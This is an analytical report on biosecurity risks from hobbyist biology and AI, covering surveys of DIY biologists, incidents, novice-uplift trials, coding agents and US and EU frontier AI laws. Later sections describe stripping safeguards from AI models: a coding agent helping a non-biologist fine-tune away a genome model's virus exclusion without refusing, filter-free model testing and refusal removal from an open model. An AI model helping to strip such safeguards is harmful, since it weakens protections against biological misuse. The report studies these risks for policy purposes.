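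| | Grushkin and colleagues, 2013 | Eireiner, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 359 | 152 |
| Education | 83% had a degree, including 27% with a master's and 19% with a doctorate-level degree | 92% had some college education; 76% held or were studying for a natural science degree |
| Used a community laboratory | 46% | 53% |
| Used a home laboratory | 26% | 50% |
| Used an institution's laboratory | 28% | 20% academic, 13% company |

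Not all of the degrees in the 2013 survey were in biology, and the doctorates included law degrees. Still, about 15% of respondents had studied biology at doctoral level, a very high share for a hobby.

Many members also have professional experience. In Eireiner's survey, 57% of respondents (about 87 people) had worked in academia. Of the 68 who reported no academic job, 43% (about 29) had worked in the life sciences industry or related fields. Together, these two groups make up roughly three quarters of the respondents, although some of the academic jobs may have had nothing to do with biology.

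"Amateur" is an accurate word for people in community and home laboratories if it means that they do the work in their own time for their own reasons, but misleading if it means that they don't know what they are doing. Eireiner argues that "DIY" refers to making do with few resources, and proposes "extra-institutional science" instead.

A person can be an expert in one part of biology and a beginner in another. Scudellari, in *Biology Hacklabs*, describes Patrik D'haeseleer, a professional at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory who analysed the genomes of soil bacteria by computer but had never learned to grow bacteria on a plate. D'haeseleer took up DIY biology to learn the practical side. Such uneven expertise matters for AI because a model might supply just the knowledge that a partly trained person lacks.

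Most of the work in 2013 was elementary. Over the previous two years, about 45% of respondents had added a gene to bacteria, and 13% had synthesised a gene. Grushkin and colleagues compare them to a group of computer users in which fewer than half had ever installed a ready-made program and few had written one. Nearly everyone worked at Biosafety Level 1, the lowest of four levels, which covers organisms that don't normally make healthy people ill. Only 12 of 210 respondents had worked at Level 2, mostly with human cells.

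These figures are 13 years old, and gene editing has become much easier since then. Eireiner's article is mainly about careers and workplaces, so it doesn't update the figures.

### How many work alone

Grushkin and colleagues emphasise that only 8% of members worked exclusively at home, so almost everyone had colleagues who might notice something wrong. But the other 92% includes people who did their DIY biology in ordinary academic, company or government laboratories. The report lists one person who used only this kind of laboratory, which must be a misprint because the totals add up only if the number was 32. By comparison, 23 people worked only at home.

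One of Eireiner's interviewees used slow days at an academic job to work on a private project in the employer's laboratory, with a superior's approval. This person had access to an institution's equipment and at least some of its supervision.

Home laboratories were about twice as common in the 2021 survey. The pandemic closed many community laboratories, which may explain much of the difference. The two surveys also reached different people, and Eireiner doesn't report how many respondents worked only at home. Still, relying on the 8% figure today would be unwise.

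Both surveys probably missed the people who would most worry a security official, since someone working alone with something to hide is unlikely to read a mailing list or fill in a questionnaire. Eireiner recruited through social media, mailing lists and meet-up groups, and only 107 people answered the question about where they worked.

### Injections, kits and false alarms

The movement's best-known incidents are self-experiments. In October 2017 Josiah Zayner, who has a doctorate in biophysics, injected himself in front of an audience with DNA intended to make his muscles grow. It had no visible effect. A few months later Aaron Traywick injected himself on stage with an untested herpes treatment. *Make your own laboratory* attributes this injection to Zayner, apparently by mistake. Traywick drowned in April 2018.

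Traywick ran a small biotechnology company, so the treatment counts as a company's work. Zayner also sold kits to hobbyists, so that case is borderline. Both men mainly endangered themselves, though a public demonstration can encourage imitators. Several Canadian DIY biologists told Eireiner that they wanted nothing to do with such stunts. They had a reputation to protect, but growing harmless bacteria in a shared laboratory is still different from injecting yourself on stage.

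Contaminated kits could harm people who never meant to take risks. In 2017 Bavarian authorities tested gene-editing kits for hobbyists that should have contained a harmless laboratory strain, and found disease-causing bacteria, some resistant to several antibiotics. A commercial supplier had made the mistake, but a beginner working at home would have had difficulty noticing it. Germany banned further imports. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control judged the risk to the public to be low, and there are no known illnesses from the kits.

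The same kit can be legal in one country and not in another. German law allows genetic engineering only in approved laboratories, and the federal regulator warned hobbyists in 2017 that breaking this rule could cost them up to €50,000. American rules are looser. In 2013 a group in California raised almost $500,000 online to make a glowing plant and promised seeds to more than 6,000 backers. The group never managed to deliver them, but Grushkin and colleagues point out that the seeds would have escaped regulatory oversight, so people could have planted them anywhere in the United States.

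Home laboratories also cause false alarms. In 2004 the FBI investigated Steve Kurtz, an artist in Buffalo, New York, for bioterrorism after emergency workers saw laboratory equipment in his house. He had been using harmless bacteria in his art. Prosecutors charged him only with fraud over how he had obtained them, and a judge dismissed the case in 2008.

A more recent case, in Irvine, California, involved chemicals. Police, FBI agents and firefighters went to a teenager's home in July 2026, after a February investigation into a homemade chemistry laboratory, according to MyNewsLA's *Law Enforcement Investigate Teen's Experiments in Irvine Again* (2026). Silva (2026) reported in *FBI swarms Irvine teen scientist's 2nd home after rental house raid* that the teenager was an 18-year-old university graduate doing independent cancer research, and that the family's lawyer called the response a misunderstanding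 over legal chemicals.

This record is mild for a movement of several thousand people, but it is incomplete. Someone who spills a culture in a garage usually has nobody to report it to, whereas a university researcher has a safety officer. They may also have a good reason to keep quiet, so small accidents could be fairly common without anyone else knowing.

### The Las Vegas garage

In late January 2026, police and the FBI searched a Las Vegas house that they suspected contained an illegal biological laboratory. They sent in a robot first and took air samples, according to TribLive's *1 person is arrested after a suspected biolab found at Las Vegas*. Commentators soon cited the raid as evidence about home biology. Big Think, for example, presented it as proof that the risks weren't hypothetical in an article on how easy it has become to read, write and edit DNA.

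The FBI's test results give little support to that reading. Most of the items in the garage were consistent with parts for medical test kits, according to KTNV's *Inside the Las Vegas biolab*. The garage also held some old influenza samples and components found in flu vaccines. Genetic sequencing showed that the influenza was neither new nor engineered, and the FBI saw no continuing threat to public health. Other samples carried personal information linked to local medical facilities, which raised suspicions of fraud.

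The FBI said there was no legitimate reason to keep such material in a private home. One person told KTNV they fell "deathly ill" after entering the garage, though the published results don't establish a cause. Police arrested the property manager on suspicion of improperly disposing of hazardous waste.

The house belonged to Jia Bei Zhu, who was already in custody over a laboratory in Reedley, California. Zhu's lawyer denied that his client was involved in what happened at the house. Investigators speculated that the material was left over from Reedley or from an abandoned plan to open a medical laboratory in Las Vegas.

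Zhu's California operation was a business. It sold more than a million COVID-19 tests for nearly $4 million, and in May 2026 a jury convicted Zhu on all 12 counts, including fraud and lying to regulators, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of California, in *Guilty Verdict for California Biolab Operator* (2026). Investigators from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) said they found at least 20 infectious agents at Reedley. Zhu has asked for a new trial, and sentencing is due on 14 December, according to KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026).

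The company had kept pathogens and toxins in juice and soda containers at its earlier premises in Fresno. Federal agencies concluded that the materials were part of a failed attempt to manufacture tests and posed no risk to humans. That conclusion is surprisingly strong given how the pathogens were stored and that the firm hired inexperienced staff, but nothing in it suggests a weapon.

No public finding connects the Las Vegas house to the DIY biology movement or to AI. If the material was left over from the business, AI is also unlikely to have played a large role, because Zhu's fraud ran from August 2020 to March 2023 and OpenAI released ChatGPT only in November 2022.

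Howell (2026), in *Two Illegal Biolabs Reveal Gaps in U.S. Biosecurity*, argues that the United States oversees private biological research too weakly. The case is good evidence for this narrower worry, because a company kept pathogens in soda containers for months and then moved to another town under a new name. But it shows little about what a hobbyist can do, since the garage seems to have been used for storage and the authorities haven't reported any experiments there.

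### Who has carried out biological attacks

Most of the known attackers belonged to an institution or an organised group. Letters containing anthrax killed five people and infected 17 others in the United States in 2001. The FBI attributed the letters to Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. Ivins died in 2008 before any trial, and a National Academies panel later concluded that the scientific evidence alone couldn't prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker had years of training, a government laboratory and official permission to handle anthrax.

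Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, tried repeatedly to make biological weapons in the 1990s and failed. It had a budget in the millions of dollars and up to two dozen technical members, according to CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*. The group did make a chemical weapon, the nerve agent sarin, which it released on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

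Another religious group, the Rajneeshees in Oregon, deliberately gave 751 people food poisoning in 1984, and nobody died. The attack needed much less skill than making a weapon that kills on a large scale, but the group still had its own medical facilities and a trained nurse to run the work.

In 2018 German police arrested a man in Cologne who had produced the poison ricin at home, and a court later sentenced him to ten years in prison. Ricin is a toxin and can't spread from person to person, so even a successful attack would have been limited. The case still shows that someone outside any institution can intend an attack and get part of the way to carrying it out.

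CSIS, a Washington research institute, argues that the number of people needed to develop biological weapons has been falling for a long time. The American programme employed about 4,500 people in the Second World War, while Aum Shinrikyo's had two dozen. In 2017, two Canadian scientists recreated an extinct relative of the smallpox virus for about $100,000.

The trend holds for laboratory work, but it is weaker evidence about weapons than it appears. Aum's attempts to make biological weapons failed, and the Canadians were experienced university virologists who weren't trying to make a weapon.

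### What 18 years without an attack can show

There is no known biological attack by a member of the DIY biology movement since DIYbio.org began in 2008. This rules out frequent attacks but not rare ones. Suppose that members carried out attacks at random, at a steady average rate of *r* per year. The chance of seeing none in 18 years would be

e^(−18*r*)

This chance falls to 5% when *r* is about 0.17, or one attack every six years. The record is therefore good evidence against a higher rate. If the true rate were one attack every 20 years, the chance of no attack so far would still be 41%. Even a rate that low would be very worrying if an attack could start a pandemic.

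Assuming a steady rate is also unrealistic. For most of those 18 years, members had weaker tools and no AI model that could answer questions about laboratory work, so their clean record is only weak evidence about the next ten years.

The list of past attackers has a similar problem. In 2001 nearly everyone with the skill to prepare anthrax worked for an institution, so the culprit would probably have been an insider even if outsiders with the same skill were just as likely to attack. As more people learn the techniques elsewhere, past attacks will become a worse guide to who the next attacker will be. They do show that people with training and official access can still be dangerous.

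### Openness and its limits

One reason for concern is the low cost of equipment. Hobbyists designed a machine for copying DNA that sold as a kit for $600, when a professional one cost over $2,000. People can also order DNA online, which leaves some control with the companies that screen orders. Marcus Graf, a biosecurity expert, told Big Think that "the biggest risk is the DIY option", but he meant anyone who makes DNA on their own machine to avoid placing an order, not community laboratories in particular.

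Another worry is that community laboratories exist to teach techniques to beginners, who work alongside people with doctorates. A beginner with bad intentions could learn there how to handle living material and troubleshoot a failed experiment, and ask an AI model for any other information they needed.

Defenders of the movement reply that a shared laboratory is a bad place to do something dangerous. Grushkin and colleagues write that Genspace's directors assess each new member and project for safety, and ask outside experts when they are unsure. At most laboratories, directors also approve the materials that people buy or bring in. The rooms lack the equipment to contain a pathogen, so anyone who smuggled one in would probably be the first person infected. The Scientist's *DIYbio low risk high potential* argues that critics overestimate the members' abilities and underestimate their ethics.

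In 2011, European and American delegates from the community biology movement drafted separate codes of ethics, both calling for openness, safe practices and exclusively peaceful purposes. The codes are voluntary, and not everyone has signed up to them. Members can also take questions to volunteer biosafety professionals.

The FBI chose to work with the community. It held conferences with leading members in 2011 and 2012, and most directors of American community laboratories got to know an agent they could call. This gives members a way to report suspicions, and agents who have visited a community laboratory are less likely to mistake a harmless one for a threat.

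These arguments are convincing for people who join a community laboratory. One Canadian told Eireiner that it is hard to succeed at DIY biology without being part of the community. If so, the protection would extend to nearly everyone. The claim may well be true of beginners, but it is less convincing for a trained biologist working in a garage. It could also become less true of beginners if AI replaces the advice they now get from other members.

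A lack of money may also weaken the protection. Most of the Canadian and British members Eireiner interviewed said finances were their communities' biggest problem, and a few people do most of the organising. When a community laboratory closes, its members lose the directors who approved their materials and the colleagues who watched them work. Some will give up biology, but others will continue at home.

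## Trials of what novices can do in biology with AI

Researchers can test directly whether an AI model replaces the advice a beginner would otherwise get from experienced colleagues. They give AI to some beginners and not to others, set everyone the same laboratory work, and count how many in each group complete it. In the largest public trial of this kind, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025, AI made no clear difference to how many people finished.

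### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial run by the research group Active Site. The group recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions (156 hours) in a fully equipped laboratory. The organisers told them what to achieve but not how, and they had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

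The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The organisers blocked chatbots and AI search summaries for the internet group. Participants in both groups worked alone and couldn't email or message an expert. Assessors didn't know which group each result came from.

Together, the five tasks modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers chose a harmless virus and designed the tasks so that they didn't join up into a real project. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Before the trial began, Active Site registered the number of people who would complete all three as its main measure.

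Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about 76% of the time.

This is weak evidence that AI is useless to novices, because so few people in either group finished. Active Site had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, while subject experts and forecasters with strong track records had expected 12% and 27%. At the low rates that occurred, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17%. So it would probably have detected a very large effect but could easily have missed a moderate one.

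The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, helped fund the study and had a representative on its advisory board. The registered plan and blind assessment made it hard for a funder to influence the result.

### What the interval allows

To get more information from the data, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62.

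Suppose that 20% of novices succeed at some task without AI. The best estimate is then that 28% would succeed with it, but the interval runs from 15% to 52%, so AI could slightly hinder novices, make no difference, or more than double their success rate. Under the model, the probability that AI helps at all is about 85%. The trial is not proof that AI doesn't help novices or that it improves their success rate by 42%. Given the interval, though, a fivefold effect from mid-2025 models is very unlikely. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* similarly concludes with "some confidence" that there was no large effect.

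Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they registered in advance.

Modest gains at single tasks could still add up to a large one. If AI multiplied the chance of success at each of three independent tasks by 1.42, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by

1.42³ ≈ 2.9

The trial shows no sign of this. For the core sequence, the same statistical model gives a ratio of only 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. One likely reason is that someone who struggles with one task tends to struggle with the others.

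People with AI got further before they stopped. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These are not 21 independent pieces of evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. A model that accounts for this puts the probability that AI helped people progress at 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

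The clearest gain was in growing cells. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059), and they succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025). However, Hong and colleagues tested four tasks separately without correcting for the number of tests. Even if AI did nothing, the chance that at least one of four independent tests would give a P value below 0.05 is

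1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19%

Faster progress matters more outside the trial, because a hobbyist has no eight-week deadline. Someone who reaches a late step sooner has more time to keep trying.

Between the second week and the eighth, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Participants who used AI most were no better at growing cells than those who used it little.

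### A much larger effect on a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found far more uplift on tasks done entirely on a computer. They gave 57 novices eight sets of biology tasks, from multiple-choice questions to coding problems that could take up to 13 hours. They reported that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87.

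The 4.16 figure is an odds ratio, which overstates the increase in accuracy. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly 3.4-fold. That is a large gain, but novices with AI still got most answers wrong.

Novices with AI nevertheless beat experts without it on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. On a virology troubleshooting test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. The comparison may favor the novices, since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

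The models often did better alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% on its own, while novices using AI scored 25%. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better, so some novices probably rejected correct answers from the models.

Novices did no better with AI on one long virology task, scoring 53% with it and 58% without it. Everyone doing that task had received the scientific paper that described the relevant method. Zhang and colleagues think this explains the result. If so, much of AI's value on other tasks came from finding the right information. But they had also left out part of the instructions by mistake, so the explanation is uncertain.

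The study is less solid than its narrow interval suggests. Ten people without a scientific background answered the questions in six of the eight task sets, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific training and could program, and most did a single task. Some participants had tested language models before, so they may have been better than ordinary novices at getting answers from the models.

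### How both results can be true

| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 153 | 57 |
| Work | Laboratory tasks over eight weeks | Questions and coding problems |
| Measure | Completed all three core tasks | Accuracy |
| Without AI | 6.6% | About 5% |
| With AI | 5.2% | Just over 17% |

The two headline figures, 1.42 and 4.16, aren't directly comparable because the first is a ratio of success rates and the second is a ratio of odds. With a starting accuracy of 5%, Zhang and colleagues' interval means that accuracy improved by a factor of between 2.4 and 5.3. That range barely overlaps with the laboratory range of 0.74 to 2.62, so the difference is probably real and needs an explanation.

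If a model knows the answer to a computer task, the novice only has to copy it. In a laboratory, the novice also has to carry out the answer by hand, often over several days, and notice when something has gone wrong. Asking the right question and recognising a bad reply take some expertise too. A model can therefore score higher than a virologist in an exam and still be of limited use to somebody who can't tell whether their cells are healthy.

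A later study of the same participants suggests that a lack of hands-on skill only partly explains why the novices failed. If it were the main reason, that would be reassuring, because a chatbot can't easily give novices this skill, and the obstacle would remain even as the models learned more biology.

### Bad advice and clumsy hands

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, reviewed the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks, concentrating on the task of assembling DNA. Before any practical work, participants had to decide which materials to combine and by what method, which they could do entirely on a computer.

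Of the 77 people with AI, 60 got as far as requesting materials. According to the original records, 56 of them requested the right ones, but only 12 of those 56 succeeded. By those figures, the other 44 had a good plan but failed to carry it out, so lack of practical skill looked like the main obstacle.

The records were misleading because many people had requested several materials at once, including the right ones. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 people used the wrong materials in their last attempt. Another four chose the right materials but the wrong method, which left 29 whose plan could have worked.

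(29 ÷ 60) × (12 ÷ 29) ≈ 48% × 41% ≈ 20%

Of those who began the task, 20% succeeded, compared with up to 41% of those who had made the right choices. Of the 48 people who began and failed, 31 had a plan that couldn't have worked however well they carried it out, and the other 17 had a workable plan.

Bad advice from the models accounts for much of what was wrong with those plans. Hong and colleagues had already noted that the models often gave incorrect information for this task, and it was the only task in which the AI group had a lower final success rate than the internet group. The cause matters for forecasting because developers can correct bad advice by releasing a better model, whereas each novice needs time to learn practical skills.

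The 41% is an upper estimate of how often the others would have succeeded with a perfect plan, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. If all 60 had chosen correctly and succeeded at that rate, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. The true number with perfect advice could be anywhere between 12 and 25.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes and handle badly worded questions much better, and they expect future trials to find more uplift. But nobody gave the newer models to a new group of novices. A better answer to a question from 2025 doesn't show that the person would have followed it or succeeded at the next step. A new trial would also need a new internet group for comparison.

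SecureBio works to reduce biological risks and had argued nine days earlier that people overrate the hands-on barrier, so an independent recount of the notebooks would be valuable. RAND's involvement is somewhat reassuring.

### How long tacit knowledge takes to learn

The earlier SecureBio article is about *tacit knowledge*, the skills and intuitions that are hard to write down or teach because people acquire them through experience. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the term lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that learning to follow a whole procedure correctly takes weeks to months, and diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years of experience.

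Jia and colleagues conclude that inexperience is weak protection against misuse, because they believe the simplest route needs only the basic skills. As evidence that ordinary people can learn these skills, they cite the 7,500 students who take part each year in iGEM, the genetic engineering contest. But those students usually have teachers and teammates, and the estimates of learning time come from the SecureBio scientists' own laboratory experience.

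Active Site's trial is a better test because its participants had no teacher, and it partly supports the argument. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells within eight weeks. Hong and colleagues had expected this to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. But so few participants passed the opening exercise, which only tested whether they could measure small amounts of liquid accurately, that on the second day the organisers relaxed the requirement for moving on to the next tasks. Only nine of the 153 participants across both groups completed the core sequence.

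The recount of the notebooks makes those nine harder to interpret. Many of the failures in one of the three tasks came from bad plans, so the low completion rate doesn't prove that practical skill is rare. The trial can't show how many people would have finished with good plans throughout.

### Undergraduates and hobbyists

About 81% of the trial's participants were undergraduates, and half were studying a biological science. Many members of the do-it-yourself biology movement, by contrast, have already worked in academia or industry, so the trial is a poor guide to what they can do.

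The participants had it easier than a hobbyist would. Active Site supplied the equipment and materials, gave everyone safety training and four hours of instruction in using AI, and paid them by the hour. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding from the results that participants could have bought supplies or set up a laboratory themselves, or carried out a whole project without further expertise.

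But a hobbyist can do things the trial prohibited, such as asking a friend, posting a question on a forum, reading in the evenings and continuing for a year. A trial that bans human advice may overstate how much AI adds for somebody with knowledgeable friends, and understate how much that person can achieve overall.

The trial ran without safety classifiers, which makes it more relevant to independent actors, who can run uncensored models. By late 2026 a hobbyist could probably download an uncensored model at least as capable as those in the trial, if open-weight models lag no further behind in biology than on general tests.

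Ordinary safeguards may not have been much of an obstacle in 2025. Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of their participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past them. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because some of those participants may not have asked for anything the model was trained to refuse.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns people with some training. They can ask AI better questions and spot more of its mistakes, so it may help them more than it helps novices. No one seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial of trained people. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an essay by Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, on why this gap is hard to fill. Experts are harder to recruit, and there is no simple way to score original research.

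### Newer models without a newer trial

Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models either. According to METR, four new leading models came out during the 2025 trial, so its results were already becoming outdated when it ended. METR proposes a new trial about every six months. The first one cost $1.9 million, but METR considers a shortage of skilled organisers a bigger obstacle than money.

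Tests of the models alone show clear progress in knowledge. In April 2026 SecureBio tested pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the biological content filters switched off. The models exceeded every human expert score on its knowledge tests, but the results on longer practical tasks were less conclusive. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many benchmark tasks no longer give useful information about what models can do, and that recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks that may matter most for real risks.

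AI models' judgement in the laboratory seems to lag behind their knowledge. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested whether models could choose the next step in 20 real research projects, using only the records available at the time. The best two models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria for matching what the laboratory had decided. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint was often enough to show that a model had the necessary knowledge. Experts can provide such hints and novices usually can't, which is another reason to expect trained people to benefit more from AI.

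A September 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that professional researchers also use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory, according to Peter Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

If a new trial did find a large effect, the danger would probably grow by less than the success rate. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. This is only an opinion, but a reasonable one, because a novice who can do the laboratory work still needs a motive and materials.

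### Coding agents and biological models

Biological AI models, like language models, could help somebody misuse biology. Scientists use these models, which are trained on data such as genomes or protein structures, to predict how a biological molecule will behave. People who study these risks have usually distinguished between the two, saying that language models "raise the floor" by helping novices do what experts already can, while biological models "raise the ceiling" by letting experts do something new.

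Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, argue that coding agents are breaking down this division. Their article appeared on the blog of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. An agent that writes and runs software can operate a biological AI model for somebody who doesn't know how. It could also help that person remove the model's safeguards or, eventually, build a new model for a harmful purpose.

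NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) gives some support to the claim that agents make these tools more accessible, concluding that better coding agents have lowered the barriers to computational biology. The blog post *Five things (July 2, 2026)* (2026) describes a RAND test in which seven agents had to name the right biological tool for a stated purpose. Many got about 80% right, but all did worse when the same question came up as part of a realistic piece of work.

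Righetti and colleagues' own evidence concerns the removal of safeguards. The developers of an open-weight genome model deliberately left certain viruses out of its training data, and two expert teams showed that fine-tuning could partly undo this safeguard. In March 2026 Lukosiute, who had no background in biology, repeated the teams' work over a weekend with Anthropic's Claude Code, for about $760. The agent did most of the difficult parts and never refused.

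As with the filtered language models, fine-tuning added an ability. But the experiment is weak evidence for a general conclusion. It had no control group and involved only one person, who also co-wrote the article. Lukosiute had worked as an AI engineer, and so was a novice in biology but not in fine-tuning models. The project also used training code that one of the expert teams hadn't had, so it's hard to tell how much of the time saved was due to the agent.

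The result was modest. The altered model clearly improved at predicting the virus sequences it had trained on, which could be partly memorisation. On a smaller set of sequences it hadn't seen, the improvement was not statistically significant (P = 0.10). Predicting a sequence is also far from designing a dangerous organism, let alone making one. Righetti and colleagues say the risk from the altered model is probably low, since other public models already do better at the same tasks. They present the experiment as a warning about more capable biological models with equally fragile safeguards.

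Small groups can already build strong biological models. Three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built one in four months that matched the accuracy of AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the structures of proteins and other molecules. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces a test of whether agents can recreate such tools from limited public information. AISI expects agents to improve at this task, which would make keeping a dangerous tool private less useful for its developer.

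Hobbyists may be limited much more by data than by code. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million in 2021, while the protein data it learned from had taken decades and about $12 billion to collect. A coding agent can save a hobbyist much of the programming, but it can't replace those decades of laboratory work. How much protection this gives depends on the problem, since some narrow tasks may need little data. Institutions also keep publishing more data.

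## What oversight can reach in each case

Anthropic could patch Fable 5 for every user at once, but nobody can remotely patch a model file saved on a hobbyist's own computer. Oversight of hobbyists therefore has to work through the businesses that supply them with models, hosting, payment services or DNA, or through the police once somebody commits a crime.

| Who can act | What they have tried | What happened | Lawful activity it burdens |
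|---|---|---|---|
| Base-model developer | Filtering training data; delaying or withholding the weights | Can work before release, but nobody can recall published weights | Research on open models, private use at home |
| Hosting site | Removing models | Hugging Face took down a model advertised for cyberattacks and left similar ones up | Security work, fiction, research on safeguards |
| Redistributor | One of the three largest accounts disappeared | Copies survived elsewhere | Compressed versions of ordinary models |
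| Payment company | Pressure on Civitai | Civitai banned models of real people, and users moved over 5,000 to Hugging Face | Legal adult images, satire |
| DNA supplier | Mostly voluntary screening of orders | Uneven practice across the industry | Orders from community laboratories |
| Police and prosecutors | Arrests; new offences covering images and tools | They reach offenders whom somebody identifies, usually after the harm | Privacy, if searches become broader |

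### Why frontier laws miss hobbyists

Three American states have passed safety laws for the largest AI models, with almost identical thresholds.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Computing power used in training | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
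| Annual revenue that triggers the heaviest duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

None of these laws exempts hobbyists by name. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers individuals and any "group of persons acting in concert", which would include a volunteer collective. Hobbyists fall outside the act because they use so little computing power. Nous Research's 2023 fine-tune of LLaMA took at most about 4.5 × 10^20 operations, and reaching 10^26 operations would take some 220,000 such runs.

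A hobbyist who spends a weekend fine-tuning a frontier model could produce another frontier model under the New York and California laws, because their computing thresholds include both the original training and any later fine-tuning, as the law firm Davis Polk explains. But under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer counts as a "frontier developer" only if it has itself used, or intends to use, that much computing power. The Illinois wording is slightly looser, but even if it covered a hobbyist, the duties to hire auditors and publish a safety framework would apply only above $500 million in revenue.

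The laws also concern very large-scale harm. California and Illinois define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Likeness models used to humiliate thousands of women one at a time don't meet that definition, whoever makes them.

The thresholds can also miss the base models, which is a more serious gap. Epoch AI estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 operations, about one-seventeenth of the threshold. A company can therefore supply hobbyists with a strong model and have no duties under any of the three laws. This gap should narrow as training runs grow. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports projections of about 30 models above the threshold by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, compared with a handful now. The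 laws apply to developers anywhere whose models are accessible in those states, but a state would struggle to collect a fine from a foreign company with no American assets.

California's legislators wrote into SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

Leaving hobbyists out of these laws is reasonable. An annual audit of someone who publishes a single altered model would cost a lot and reveal little, since most of the model's ability came from the original developer. Leaving out the hosts is harder to justify. New York's law doesn't cover companies that only host or build on other people's models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This exempts thousands of ordinary businesses, but also the site that distributes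 most altered models to the public.

### A hobby fine-tune under the European rule

Under the EU's AI Act, someone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Even then, the duties cover only the modification.

The Nous fine-tune is a fair test, because Meta reported how long it took to train the LLaMA model that Nous started from:

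400 chip-hours ÷ 135,168 chip-hours ≈ 0.3%

The threshold is 33%, so Nous was below it by a factor of more than 100.

Developers often don't publish such figures. If the modifier can't find or estimate the original computing power, the threshold becomes a third of 10^23 operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10^25 for one that the Act classes as a systemic risk, as the law firm Freshfields explains. Anthropic's removal of most of GLM-5.3's refusals took about 2,200 GPU-hours. Assume that each chip ran at 10^15 operations per second, roughly the peak speed of an Nvidia H100:

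2,200 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 ≈ 7.9 × 10^21 operations

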